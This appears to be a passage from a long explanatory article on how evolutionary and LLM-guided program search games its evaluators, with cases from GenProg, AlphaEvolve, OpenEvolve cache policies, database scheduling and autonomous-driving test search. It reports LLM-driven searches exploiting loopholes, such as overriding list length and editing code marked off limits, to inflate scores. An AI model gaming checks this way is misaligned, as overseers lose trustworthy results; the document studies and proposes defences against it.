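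The instruction count is a less direct measure of delay than running time, but it worked much better as a score because it is nearly free of noise. Petsios and colleagues also tried scoring inputs by running time on the OpenBSD code, since time is what the attacker wants to waste. They kept an input only if it ran for longer than every earlier one, and the slowdown never exceeded 23%. Other activity on the computer makes measured times fluctuate, so an ordinary input can set a record because the processor happened to be busy. A slightly slower input that runs at a quiet moment will then fail to beat it. This is an example of the optimiser's curse. Repeating each measurement would reduce the noise, but it would also slow the fuzzer down considerably.

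The effect of a change to the score can also depend on the program under test. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried several additions to FunFuzz's scoring, one at a time, in runs of about three hours. One addition rewarded programs that failed to compile, because they might exercise unusual parts of the compiler. It raised coverage of the C++ compiler G++ by about 8,000 lines (3%) but cut coverage of GCC, the C compiler in the same family, by about 32,000 lines (13%). The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the part of the compiler that reads the source code, which is plausible but untested.

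The same reward seemed to raise coverage by about 34,000 lines for both Clang and Clang++. However, all seven additions the team tried raised coverage of these two compilers, by 28,000 to 51,000 lines, so the unmodified runs may have done unusually badly. The figure for the unmodified Clang++ run, 653,402 lines, is also identical to that for a quite different 24-hour run on Clang, which suggests a copying error. The contrast between GCC and G++ does not depend on the Clang and Clang++ figures. The team left the reward for failed compilations out of FunFuzz's standard settings and kept only additions that had helped with all four compilers.

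## What happens when evolution writes programs?

FunFuzz evolves programs only as test inputs, but other searches evolve programs that people intend to use, and score each candidate by running it. GenProg, one of the best-known examples, repairs bugs in existing software. It takes the faulty program and a set of tests. Some tests must already pass, to record what the program should keep doing, and at least one must fail because of the bug.

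*ARJA* (2017), which introduces a later repair tool for Java, explains how GenProg varies a program. GenProg picks a statement and deletes it, replaces it with another or inserts another before it. The fitness function counts the tests that the edited program passes. A version that passes all of them is considered repaired.

### Three GenProg exploits

Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which GenProg passed its tests without repairing anything. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. This passed because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. People who write tests for human programmers can omit that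 check, because no programmer would fix a sorting program by making it always return an empty list.

GenProg also produced a program that deleted the files of correct answers. The test code compared each candidate's output with those files and gave full marks if the files were missing. Most exploits spread because offspring inherit them, but this one also affected unrelated candidates, because deleting the files changed the test for all of them. Giving each candidate a fresh copy of the files would have protected the other candidates' scores, but the program that deleted them would still have earned full marks.

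In the third case, the researchers limited processor time to stop programs that ran indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping programs use no processor time, so they never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. In all three cases, GenProg repaired the programs properly after the researchers changed the fitness function or blocked certain behaviour.

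### How many passing patches are correct?

Researchers have also judged whole sets of GenProg's patches one by one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Influence of Fault Space* (2017) calls a patch plausible if it passes every test, and correct if it also behaves the same as the developers' fix. A patch that is plausible but not correct overfits the tests.

A 2012 evaluation reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports that Qi and colleagues re-examined the results in 2015 and accepted only two of the repairs. The 2018 study also tested a Java version of GenProg on 224 bugs from the Defects4J collection.

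| Programs | Bugs | Patches that passed all tests | Patches judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 105 | 55 | 2 (4% of those that passed) |
| Java | 224 | 27 | 5 (19% of those that passed) |

*Dynamic Analysis can be Improved with Automatic Test Suite Refactoring* (2015) attributes the 53 rejected C patches to a combination of weak tests and problems with how the experiments were run, so not all of them are exploits of weak tests. Judging whether a patch is correct is also partly subjective, and *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* warns that neither set of bugs is a representative sample. Even so, in both rows, most patches that passed the tests were wrong. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) cites an analysis of GenProg and two similar tools in which many patches did harm by deleting functions of the program or opening security holes.

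The main reason is that a typical set of tests admits many more wrong patches than right ones, as *Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?* (2017) points out. Suppose $R$ correct and $W$ incorrect patches pass all the tests, and the search is equally likely to come across any of them first. The chance that the first one it finds is correct is

$$\frac{R}{R+W}$$

With 26 wrong patches for every right one, only 1 patch in 27, or about 4%, is right. Extra tests that eliminate half of the wrong patches raise this only to 1 in 14. For half of the remaining patches to be right, the tests would have to eliminate 25 of every 26 wrong ones.

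Evolution seems to matter little here. RSRepair, a tool that makes random edits without any selection between generations, could perform even better than GenProg, though very few of its patches were correct either. When there is only one failing test, an edited program either passes it or does not, so a partial repair scores no better than no repair. GenProg then has as little to guide its search as a fuzzer trying to match a 32-bit value. The approach still has some use, since GenProg's Java version correctly repaired four bugs that no other tool in the comparison could.

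### Letting a language model make the changes

In LLM-guided evolution, a large language model proposes the changes instead of a random-number generator. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is the fitness function written as code.
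2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model, along with the description and any advice from the user.
3. The model rewrites parts of the code to produce new candidates.
4. The evaluation function runs each candidate and scores it.
5. The higher-scoring candidates join the pool of possible parents, and the loop returns to step 2.

As in FunFuzz, the language model writes valid code far more often than random edits would, and it can draw on techniques from its training data, so the search needs fewer candidates. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and took millions of samples to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses more capable models and needs only thousands of samples for files of up to several hundred lines.

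A search that evolves fewer programs can be just as likely to find flaws in its evaluator. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of spheres. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and could try millions of objects in that time. The same rule scored every object, so the search was still likely to find a flaw that only one object in a million triggers.

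A language model can also find different exploits. GenProg builds patches out of statements that the program already contains. If an exploit needs five new lines that raise the score only when all five are present, random edits will almost never produce it. A language model can write all five in one proposal.

### An evaluator that the search could not edit

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve over three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems and published several papers on their findings. AlphaEvolve could not modify the evaluation function, so it could not tamper with scores in the most obvious way, but exploits were still common.

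One user found that a program had created a new type of list with a different meaning of length. The Python language allows this. An invented example shows how it could fool an evaluator that counts points after checking that no two are too close together:

```python
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1_000_000
```

Suppose a candidate program returns three points in a `LongList`, a list class it has written to report a length of a million. The evaluator's loop over the points checks three of them and finds nothing wrong, but its call to `len(points)` returns a million. The candidate can change this result without altering the evaluator because `len(points)` runs code that the candidate wrote. To close this loophole, the evaluator can run the candidate in a separate process, accept only plain numbers from it, and put them into its own list.

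AlphaEvolve's developers had tried to catch such problems before each experiment by using a critique agent, a language model with a list of known exploits in its instructions, to point out weaknesses in the set-up. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was good at spotting common loopholes. But a list of known exploits cannot cover new ones, which a language model that writes code can produce. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

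The mathematicians mostly dealt with this by trial and error. They ran short experiments, looked at pictures of the objects the programs had built, corrected the evaluation function and tried again before starting runs of several days. Reading the programs was rarely practical, since many were over 1,000 lines long.

The study does not report how many of the 2,300 experiments involved an exploit, or how many loopholes the critique agent caught and missed. Its evidence comes from interviews, messages and usage logs, and most of its authors work for the company that built the system. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The study does show that exploits persisted among expert users who had a protected evaluator, an automatic reviewer and direct contact with the developers.

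### Choosing a verifier

Georgiev and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result for most of them and improved on it for several. They concluded that the choice of verifier, the code that checks and scores a result, strongly affects what the system finds.

Some verifiers had loopholes because they tested a condition at only some of the places where it had to hold. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at every multiple of 0.01. The function

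$$f(x) = \cos(200\pi x)$$

equals 1 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes although it is negative half the time. A finer grid only requires a faster wave. A sound check also needs a limit $L$ on how steeply the function can rise or fall. No point is more than $h/2$ from the nearest grid point, where $h$ is the spacing, so the function is safe everywhere if its value at every grid point is at least

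$$\frac{Lh}{2}$$

For the cosine, $L$ is about 628 and the required value is about 3.1, so the verifier would reject it.

A verifier can also be correct and still give poor guidance. One of the problems is to arrange cylinders so that each touches every other. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for two cylinders that almost touch. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to better results in less time, for the same reason that branch distance helps a fuzzer.

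Partial credit can reward near misses that are worthless. One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study raised this problem when discussing partial scores, pointing out that a construction covering 99% of cases may look nothing like one that covers them all. The development team suggested a heavy penalty for every missing case, so that the search could pass through incomplete constructions but complete ones would still score higher.

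In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a high score is real. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system derived a proof that it worked, and a third translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The search had not selected the construction for passing Lean's check, so exploiting a loophole in the original verifier could not have helped the construction pass. In a harder version of the problem, the third system could not translate the proof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

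### A cache policy that kept everything

Outside mathematics, there is usually no proof that a result is correct. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that manage a language model's memory. While a model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model. An eviction policy decides which tokens' results to discard, ideally without making the model's answers worse.

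They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and scored each policy on RULER, a set of tests of how well a model uses information in long texts. In two of four runs with varied settings, the best policy scored 95.6, as much as a model that discards nothing. Each policy was supposed to return the positions of the $k$ most important tokens, which takes one line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
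```

The first part puts the $k$ highest-scoring positions at the end of the list, and `[-k:]` cuts off everything before them. Both evolved programs had lost the `[-k:]`, so they returned every position. The evaluator never checked how many positions they returned.

Poudel and colleagues restored the missing piece in both programs and retested them. Policies could keep only 12% of the cache in the new tests, compared with 17% during evolution, so the stricter limit may account for a small part of the drop.

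| Policy | RULER score |
|---|---|
| Nothing discarded | 95.7 |
| Poudel and colleagues' main evolved policy | 84.6 |
| Best existing method in the test | 70.6 |
| First exploiting program, repaired | 68.2 |
| Second exploiting program, repaired | 27.0 |

Both programs had the same reported score, but one was about as good as existing methods and the other was nearly useless. Once a program kept everything, the quality of its choices no longer affected its score, so selection could not preserve that quality.

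Deleting a few characters at random could have produced this exploit, without any knowledge of the evaluator. It was also easy to recognise, because a policy that throws away most of the cache should not do exactly as well as one that keeps all of it.

The exploit reappeared in a later run. This time the seed program had comments marking the selection code as off limits, and the search was supposed to change only the scoring rule. By iteration 1,073 the search had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264 a program that scored 95.6 replaced it as the best, and this program was again missing the `[-k:]`, which had been in the code marked off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them.

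Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting any edit outside the markers and telling the model about the rule. They estimate that rejecting these edits would take about ten lines of code. This would have stopped the second incident but not the first, in which the selection code was open to editing. Checking the number of positions would have stopped both.

### Controllers written as code

The same methods can write controllers. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved Python functions for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. The controller receives eight numbers, such as height, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The fitness function averages the reward over ten landings.

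The best program was 59 lines long and landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. But the program's average reward was 143.6, lower than the network's 214. Guo and colleagues conclude that evolved code suits safety-critical uses because people can read it and it succeeds more often.

The second reason is weak. If the success rates come from ten landings each, as the fitness scores do, the difference is a single landing. The failures also seem to have been worse. A landing counts as a success if it earns at least 200 points. If successful landings averaged 250 points for both controllers, the failures would have averaged about −105 for the evolved program and +160 for the network. A crash costs 100 points, so the program's failures would mostly be crashes and the network's mostly near misses. (The 250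 is an assumption, but even if the program's successes averaged only 200, its failures averaged just 12.)

Guo and colleagues report no specific check for gaming, but they ran the programs in a restricted environment, which makes it harder to tamper with files or test code. Their measure of success is a threshold on the same reward that the search maximised, so a program that exploited a flaw in the reward could raise both. The code is the best evidence that the program really lands. It brakes and corrects its tilt when high up, counters sideways drift lower down and slows further just before touchdown. A person can read its 59 lines in a few minutes, which is an advantage over a neural network with about 10,000 parameters.

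In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) ran an evolved program on a physical robot arm. The arm had to move a tower of four cubes from one container to another, one cube at a time, without ever placing a larger cube on a smaller one. This takes at least 15 moves. A second task, run only in simulation, was to put an apple in a microwave, turn it on and put bread in a fridge.

A language model wrote the evaluator too, producing eight versions in each of five generations. All the versions scored the same recordings of an untrained controller, and a language model chose the best version in each generation through ten separate judgements. The researchers then kept the winning evaluator unchanged and used it to evolve controllers for five generations, with 24 new candidates in each.

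An evaluator written this way could easily have loopholes, especially since it was chosen without any recordings of nearly successful behaviour. Sygkounas and colleagues recorded whether each controller completed the task, using a separate rule that played no part in the search, though they did not look for exploits directly. Across 54 pairs of values from three search methods, the evaluator's score correlated with the true success rate at 0.92 for the cubes and 0.87 for the household task. The final controllers scored 0.99 and 0.98 on these tasks and succeeded in 97% and 100% of trials, respectively.

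Comparing scores with success rates is a useful test for gaming, because an exploit would have produced a high score with few successes. The final success rates are stronger evidence than the correlations, because the 54 pairs include successive generations of the same runs and a correlation can stay high even when one of the 54 controllers exploits the scoring.

Success also depended on how much the conditions varied during evolution. Controllers evolved in three simulated kitchens completed the household task in 78% of trials in kitchens they had not seen. Controllers evolved in only one kitchen had a 9% success rate across all 29 kitchens. The cube controllers succeeded in 63% of trials when cylinders replaced the cubes.

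On the physical arm, the best cube program completed 9 of 10 trials, and a perception error caused the one failure. The researchers had first adjusted some constants for the real equipment in three rounds, but did not change the program's overall logic. The result shows that the program can work outside simulation, but with only ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to over 99%.

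### How much of a reported gain is real?

Papers on LLM-guided evolution often compare methods after running each once. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), three search strategies each ran 40 times on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. The ranking of the strategies often changed with the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, the strategy EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run but came first when each strategy kept the best of its 40 runs.

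A strategy with more variable results gains more from repeated runs when only the best is kept. The best of 40 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If strategy A averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and B averages 9 with a standard deviation of 2, A usually wins a comparison of single runs, but the best of 40 runs averages 12.2 for A and 13.3 for B. Both results are correct, but a paper that reports only one can mislead readers who plan a different number of runs.

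The largest gain in the study came from an exploit. For each of three workloads, the task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The evaluator checked that the schedule did not repeat any transaction, but not that it included all of them.

| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions in the best program's schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
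| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. This resembles the empty sorted list, except that this evaluator required at least a little work. Only the strategy that ranked last had a best program that scheduled every transaction.

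Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, less than either rival. AdaEvolve's lead in the single-run column may therefore also come from the exploit. At a rate of 2 in 40, the exploit has a 5% chance of appearing in a study with one run, about 14% with three runs and 87% with 40. Oved and colleagues argue that this is a reason to do more runs, since they expose flaws in the evaluator as well as giving a fairer ranking. More runs expose those flaws only if someone inspects the winners, and keeping the best run also favours exploits.

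Their experiments used a single language model and do not show that evolved programs generally fail to improve on earlier solutions. A sphere packing that passes an exact check is an improvement however many runs it took to find. The results cast more doubt on claims that one search method beats another, and on high scores from untested evaluators.

Evolutionary search may contribute little even to a genuine gain. Poudel and colleagues report that the starting program for their main cache policy already scored about 91.2, and that evolution added about 0.2 by adjusting two of its three weights. They argue that the starting program was a product of the wider process, because the ways earlier searches stalled or failed led them to choose new signals and a more demanding test. In that account, much of the credit goes to the people who diagnosed the failures and redesigned the search.

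## Can search find a controller's failures before deployment?

Ten trials on a robot arm will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand trials. Search-based testing looks for such faults by keeping the controller fixed and varying the scenario, such as the shape of the road or the moment when a pedestrian steps out. It scores each scenario by how close the controller came to failing, then keeps altering the scenarios that brought it closest. Coverage-guided fuzzers, by contrast, don't favour scenarios for bringing the controller close to failure.

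### A braking test with numbers

In one test in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a car approaches a pedestrian crossing the road. The car fails if it comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while still moving.

A simplified version shows how the search works. The pedestrian steps out $D$ metres ahead and stands still. The controller takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car needs

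$$s = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12}$$

metres to stop, so it meets the requirement with a margin of $D - s - 1$. A negative margin is a failure, and the search tries to make the margin as low as possible.

| Scenario | Speed (m/s) | Distance to pedestrian (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
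| 4 | 14 | 24 | 23.3 | −0.3 |

The search raises the speed, moves the pedestrian closer and raises the speed again, keeping each change because it reduces the margin. The first three scenarios all pass, so a search using only pass/fail results would have had no basis for building on the third.

Many requirements also involve time. Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and each operator has a rule for computing the margin. For "always stay more than 1 m away", the margin is the smallest value of the distance minus 1 m during the run. For "eventually", it is the largest value. If two requirements must both hold, the overall margin is the smaller of the two. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions a tool called S-TaLiRo that finds failures by minimising a margin of this kind.

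Combining requirements this way makes the score depend on the choice of units. Suppose a car has 2 m of clearance to spare and is 1 m/s below a speed limit. The overall margin is the smaller number, 1, so the search tries to reduce the speed margin. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 3.6 and the overall margin becomes 2, so the search tries to reduce the clearance instead. Whoever sets up the search therefore has to decide how many metres of clearance should count the same as 1 m/s of speed.

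### The most likely failure

The scenario with the lowest margin is not always useful. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the controller's lane too late for any controller to avoid a collision. Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore searches for the most probable failure.

They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when their aircraft are on a collision course. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, the test worked like this:

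1. Draw a starting situation from a statistical model of recorded radar tracks.
2. At each simulated second, choose a seed for the simulator's random-number generator. The seed determines what the pilots do when they are not following an instruction, and the simulator reports how probable those actions are.
3. Score the encounter when it ends.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, returning more often to the seeds that have led to high scores, and report the best encounter found.

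The score of an encounter is

$$G = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the aircraft nearly collide} \\ -d & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of the pilots' actions $x_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum favours likely encounters. The bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough for an improbable failure to beat a probable near miss.

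The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations. It chose the pilots' actions to cause them, so this figure is not an estimate of the risk. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about once in 5,700 encounters, compared with once in 4,600 for the older system it was to replace.

Some of the failures looked plausible. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then started to climb towards it. The system reversed its instruction too late to prevent the near miss.

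Other failures look more like exploits of the score. In several, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction and complied only after the delay, which real pilots don't normally do. The simulated pilots continue their intended manoeuvres until the delay ends, and the search selects those manoeuvres. Under the model, a descent just after an instruction to climb therefore appears to be no less likely than a descent at any other time.

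In another case, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended fast. Lee and colleagues considered this combination very rare in operation, yet the model gave it a probability density about 12 times that of the altitude crossing. The comparison is rough because the encounters had different starting points and lengths, but it shows that a failure can be "most likely" under the model and still may be rare in operation.

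### Starting from near misses

One simulated drive can take several minutes, so discarding a test that ends safely wastes that time. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called Foresee that reuses such tests. In a drive that ended without a collision, Foresee ranks the moments when another road user came close to the car's path, or would have if the car had moved slightly differently. It then cuts a short clip around each of the riskiest moments, changes the nearest road user's vehicle model or steering angle, and runs the altered clips.

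The experiments ran 34,416 simulations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Foresee exposed 128.70% more failures than a version that assessed risk at random, and found them 2.49 times as fast. This comparison shows how much the forecasts contribute. Foresee also exposed 38.09% more failures than SelfOracle, an earlier tool for predicting misbehaviour.

It is harder to judge how many of these failures matter, because some of the collisions may be cases of another car swerving into the one under test. One alteration gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from CARLA's full range. Naziri and colleagues describe the altered scenarios as "valid and realistic by design" because they stay within the simulator's limits.

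### Failures that other simulators do not reproduce

A simulator can also make a controller look worse than it is. If the simulated margin is the real margin plus an error, a search for the lowest margin favours scenarios with a large negative error. Sims's swimmers exploited simulator errors to score well, and here the search exploits such errors to make a good controller appear to fail.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) had the same lane-keeping controller drive the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The controller stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

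MultiSim, a search method, runs every candidate road in two simulators. It favours roads that cause a large deviation from the centre of the lane in both, give similar results in the two, and differ from earlier roads. In the MultiSim study, a failure is valid if it recurs in simulators that the search did not use, and invalid otherwise.

The team tested three lane-keeping controllers, all neural networks, with each of the three pairs of simulators. For comparison, they also searched in one simulator at a time, and tried an older method, DSS, which searches in two simulators separately and then runs the scenarios from each in the other. Most searches lasted six hours, and the team repeated each one six or ten times. A controller failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the centre of the lane. To validate a failure, they reran the scenario five times in each simulator that the search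 had not used, and the controller had to fail every time.

| Search method | Valid failures | Invalid failures |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSim (two simulators together) | 70% | 30% |
| DSS (two simulators separately) | 65% | 35% |
| One simulator | 47% | 53% |

More than half of the failures from a single simulator were therefore invalid by this definition. MultiSim's advantage is less clear than the table suggests, because its failures had to pass a check in only one further simulator, while those from a single simulator had to pass in two. If each further simulator had an independent 70% chance of confirming a failure, 70% of MultiSim's failures would pass, compared with 49% of those from a single simulator. The team found almost exactly these rates, so the table alone doesn't show that searching in two simulators at once leads to better scenarios than searching in one and checking the scenarios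 in others afterwards.

Results were mixed on the number of valid failures found in the same time, which is a fairer measure. For one controller, Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair. For another, two pairs found more than either of their simulators did alone. The choice of pair also mattered a lot. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% and 98% of the failures were valid for two controllers, but only 25% for the third.

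Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than a road test. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compares simulated tests with runs of a small physical vehicle, and separately examines the gap between simulation and reality in actuation, perception and behaviour. Three simulators could share an error in any of these areas and still agree with one another.

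### The same test with different results

A scenario can even pass on one run and fail on another in the same simulator with nothing changed. Programmers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random scenarios ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving system. For the least stable requirement in each combination, 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74% of the scenarios were flaky. The 1% came from the simplest tests, which had a single-lane road and no other traffic.

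If a flaky scenario fails in one run out of ten on average, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the failure. But a developer who then reruns it once will probably see it pass and may dismiss the report.

Amini and colleagues also compared random testing with one run per scenario and with ten. For the driving system Pylot in the CARLA simulator, ten runs raised the number of scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle from 19 to 66 in 1,000. But this took 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000. Running 10,000 different scenarios once each would have found about 190 failures at the single-run rate. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for judging a scenario that already looks dangerous than for finding new ones.

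Amini and colleagues argue that discarding flaky scenarios would be a mistake. They watched recordings of 40 and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary traffic in which small differences changed the result, such as whether the car hit another vehicle. A controller that causes a collision in only some runs still has a problem.

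Flakiness is a particular problem for adaptive stress testing, which records each failure as a list of seeds and relies on the simulator to replay it exactly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that common simulators behave unpredictably despite seeds that should prevent it, and lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes among the causes.

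### Collisions that the simulator misses

Simulator errors can hide failures as well as create them. In *ICSFuzz* (2024), Fu, Huang and colleagues show that CARLA's collision detector sometimes misses crashes. In one case, the corner of a car hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over, but the detector did not register the collision, so a tester that relied on it would have recorded a safe drive.

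Their tool, ICSFuzz, starts from known collisions and changes details such as the vehicles' speeds in small steps. It looks for cases in which two road users' bounding boxes overlap by more than a set amount but the detector reports no collision. It found 10 to 20 times as many missed collisions as DriveFuzz, an existing testing tool to which the team had added the same check.

Overlapping boxes do not prove contact, since a box around a bicycle contains a lot of empty space. However, CARLA's developers confirmed all the missed collisions that the team reported. A score based on the smallest distance between vehicles would probably have flagged most of them too, which is a good reason not to rely on the collision detector alone when deciding whether a test passed.

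### When is the controller to blame?

A collision can recur in every simulator without being the controller's fault. In the braking example, let the pedestrian step out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. Even a controller that reacted instantly and braked at 8 m/s², about the limit for many cars on a dry road, would need 12.25 m to stop. The formula gives this scenario a margin of −14.3 m, so the search ranks it far above scenario 4, which a better controller could have handled. The tester can avoid this by rejecting any scenario in which

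$$D < \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8} + 1$$

because no amount of braking could then keep the car 1 m away.

Few traffic situations have such a simple limit. As an alternative, Lee and colleagues offer a differential version of their method, which runs two simulations with the same seeds, one with the new controller and one with an older one. The search scores highest when only the new controller fails. If the old controller avoided the collision, the collision was avoidable, at least in the simulator. This approach cannot find faults that both controllers share.

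For a driving system made of several parts, developers also want to know which part failed. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, argue that scoring a search on closeness to collision steers it towards the weakest part and leaves the others poorly tested. When they examined the failures that two existing testers found in Pylot, they could not attribute 47 of 98 from one tester, or 190 of 265 from the other, to a single part. Several parts may have failed together in these cases, so the controller could still be partly at fault.

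MoDitector instead rewards errors in a chosen part and penalises errors in the rest. It found an average of 216.7 failures that it could trace to the chosen part, compared with 79.0 for the best of the other testers.

### The cost of a second simulator

Running every scenario in two detailed simulators is slow. SimFusion pairs a detailed simulator with a simple one. The simple one is 1.8 to 4 times as fast because it skips most of the physics and gives the controller perfect information about its surroundings. At the start, SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict when they will agree. During the search, each scenario runs in the simple simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.

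The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all the agreement was on scenarios that passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and when they disagreed, the simple one had usually missed a failure.

In the same time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, because SimFusion also beat a version that chose between the simulators at random. But it found only 17% more failures than that version for one driving system and 22% more for the other. The random version must therefore have found about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, so most of the gain came from mixing the simulators, not from the classifier.

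The simple simulator also missed some failures. When the team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in it and reran them in the detailed simulator, 20% failed for an emergency-braking test and 16% for a motorway test. All of these counts assume the detailed simulator is correct, but the detailed simulators were CARLA and BeamNG, the two in which Amini and colleagues had found flaky tests.

### Are invalid failures wasted?

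An invalid failure may still be useful to someone who maintains the simulator, because it exposes a fault whose repair makes every later test more reliable. For example, one of the missed collisions in CARLA received an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Feldt's aircraft controllers also exposed a simulator fault, the overflow in his braking simulation.

The reply depends on someone being able to fix the simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco note that developers usually have to take a simulator as it is and cannot trace or fix such faults. An invalid failure therefore mostly wastes their time.

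Ignoring invalid failures is also risky, because a failure that appears in only one simulator may still come from a weakness in the controller. Neural networks that steer from camera images are sensitive to changes in lighting and noise, and each simulator draws the road differently. A controller that leaves its lane in only one simulator might therefore do the same on a real road in unusual light. If one simulator is more realistic than the others, it may also be the only one that can reproduce a real fault, and a rule that requires the simulators to agree would discard that failure.

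## What should a safety-critical system demand of an optimised controller?

When the testing is over, someone has to decide whether the controller goes into a car or an aircraft. The worry that gaming could spoil this decision rests on four premises:

1. A search keeps the controllers with the highest scores, whether their points come from good behaviour or from an error in the evaluator.
2. The evaluator of any complicated system contains errors, because no simulator or formula covers everything that matters.
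3. The search tries enough candidates to reach some of those errors.
4. The checks before release share the errors, so the resulting behaviour passes them too.

If all four premises hold, a dangerous controller can enter service with excellent test results. The first premise describes what a search does, and few engineers would dispute the second. The third depends on how easily a search can reach the errors, but the cases from robotics, games and program repair show that searches of ordinary size do reach them.

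The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In the documented cases, somebody noticed the exploit, often because the score was too good or the behaviour looked absurd. This is only mildly reassuring, because a collection of anecdotes can't include exploits that nobody noticed.

### Wrong assumptions outside the simulator

A sceptic can reply that the real world has no simulator bugs. Feldt's braking software, which relied on an arithmetic overflow, would have failed its first test on real equipment. On this view, engineers find and patch such exploits early, so specification gaming is only a laboratory problem.

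Krakovna and colleagues answer that the underlying fault is a wrong assumption, and that designers make such assumptions about real systems too. They add that these assumptions mostly concern details the designer never considered, and that harder tasks involve more such details.

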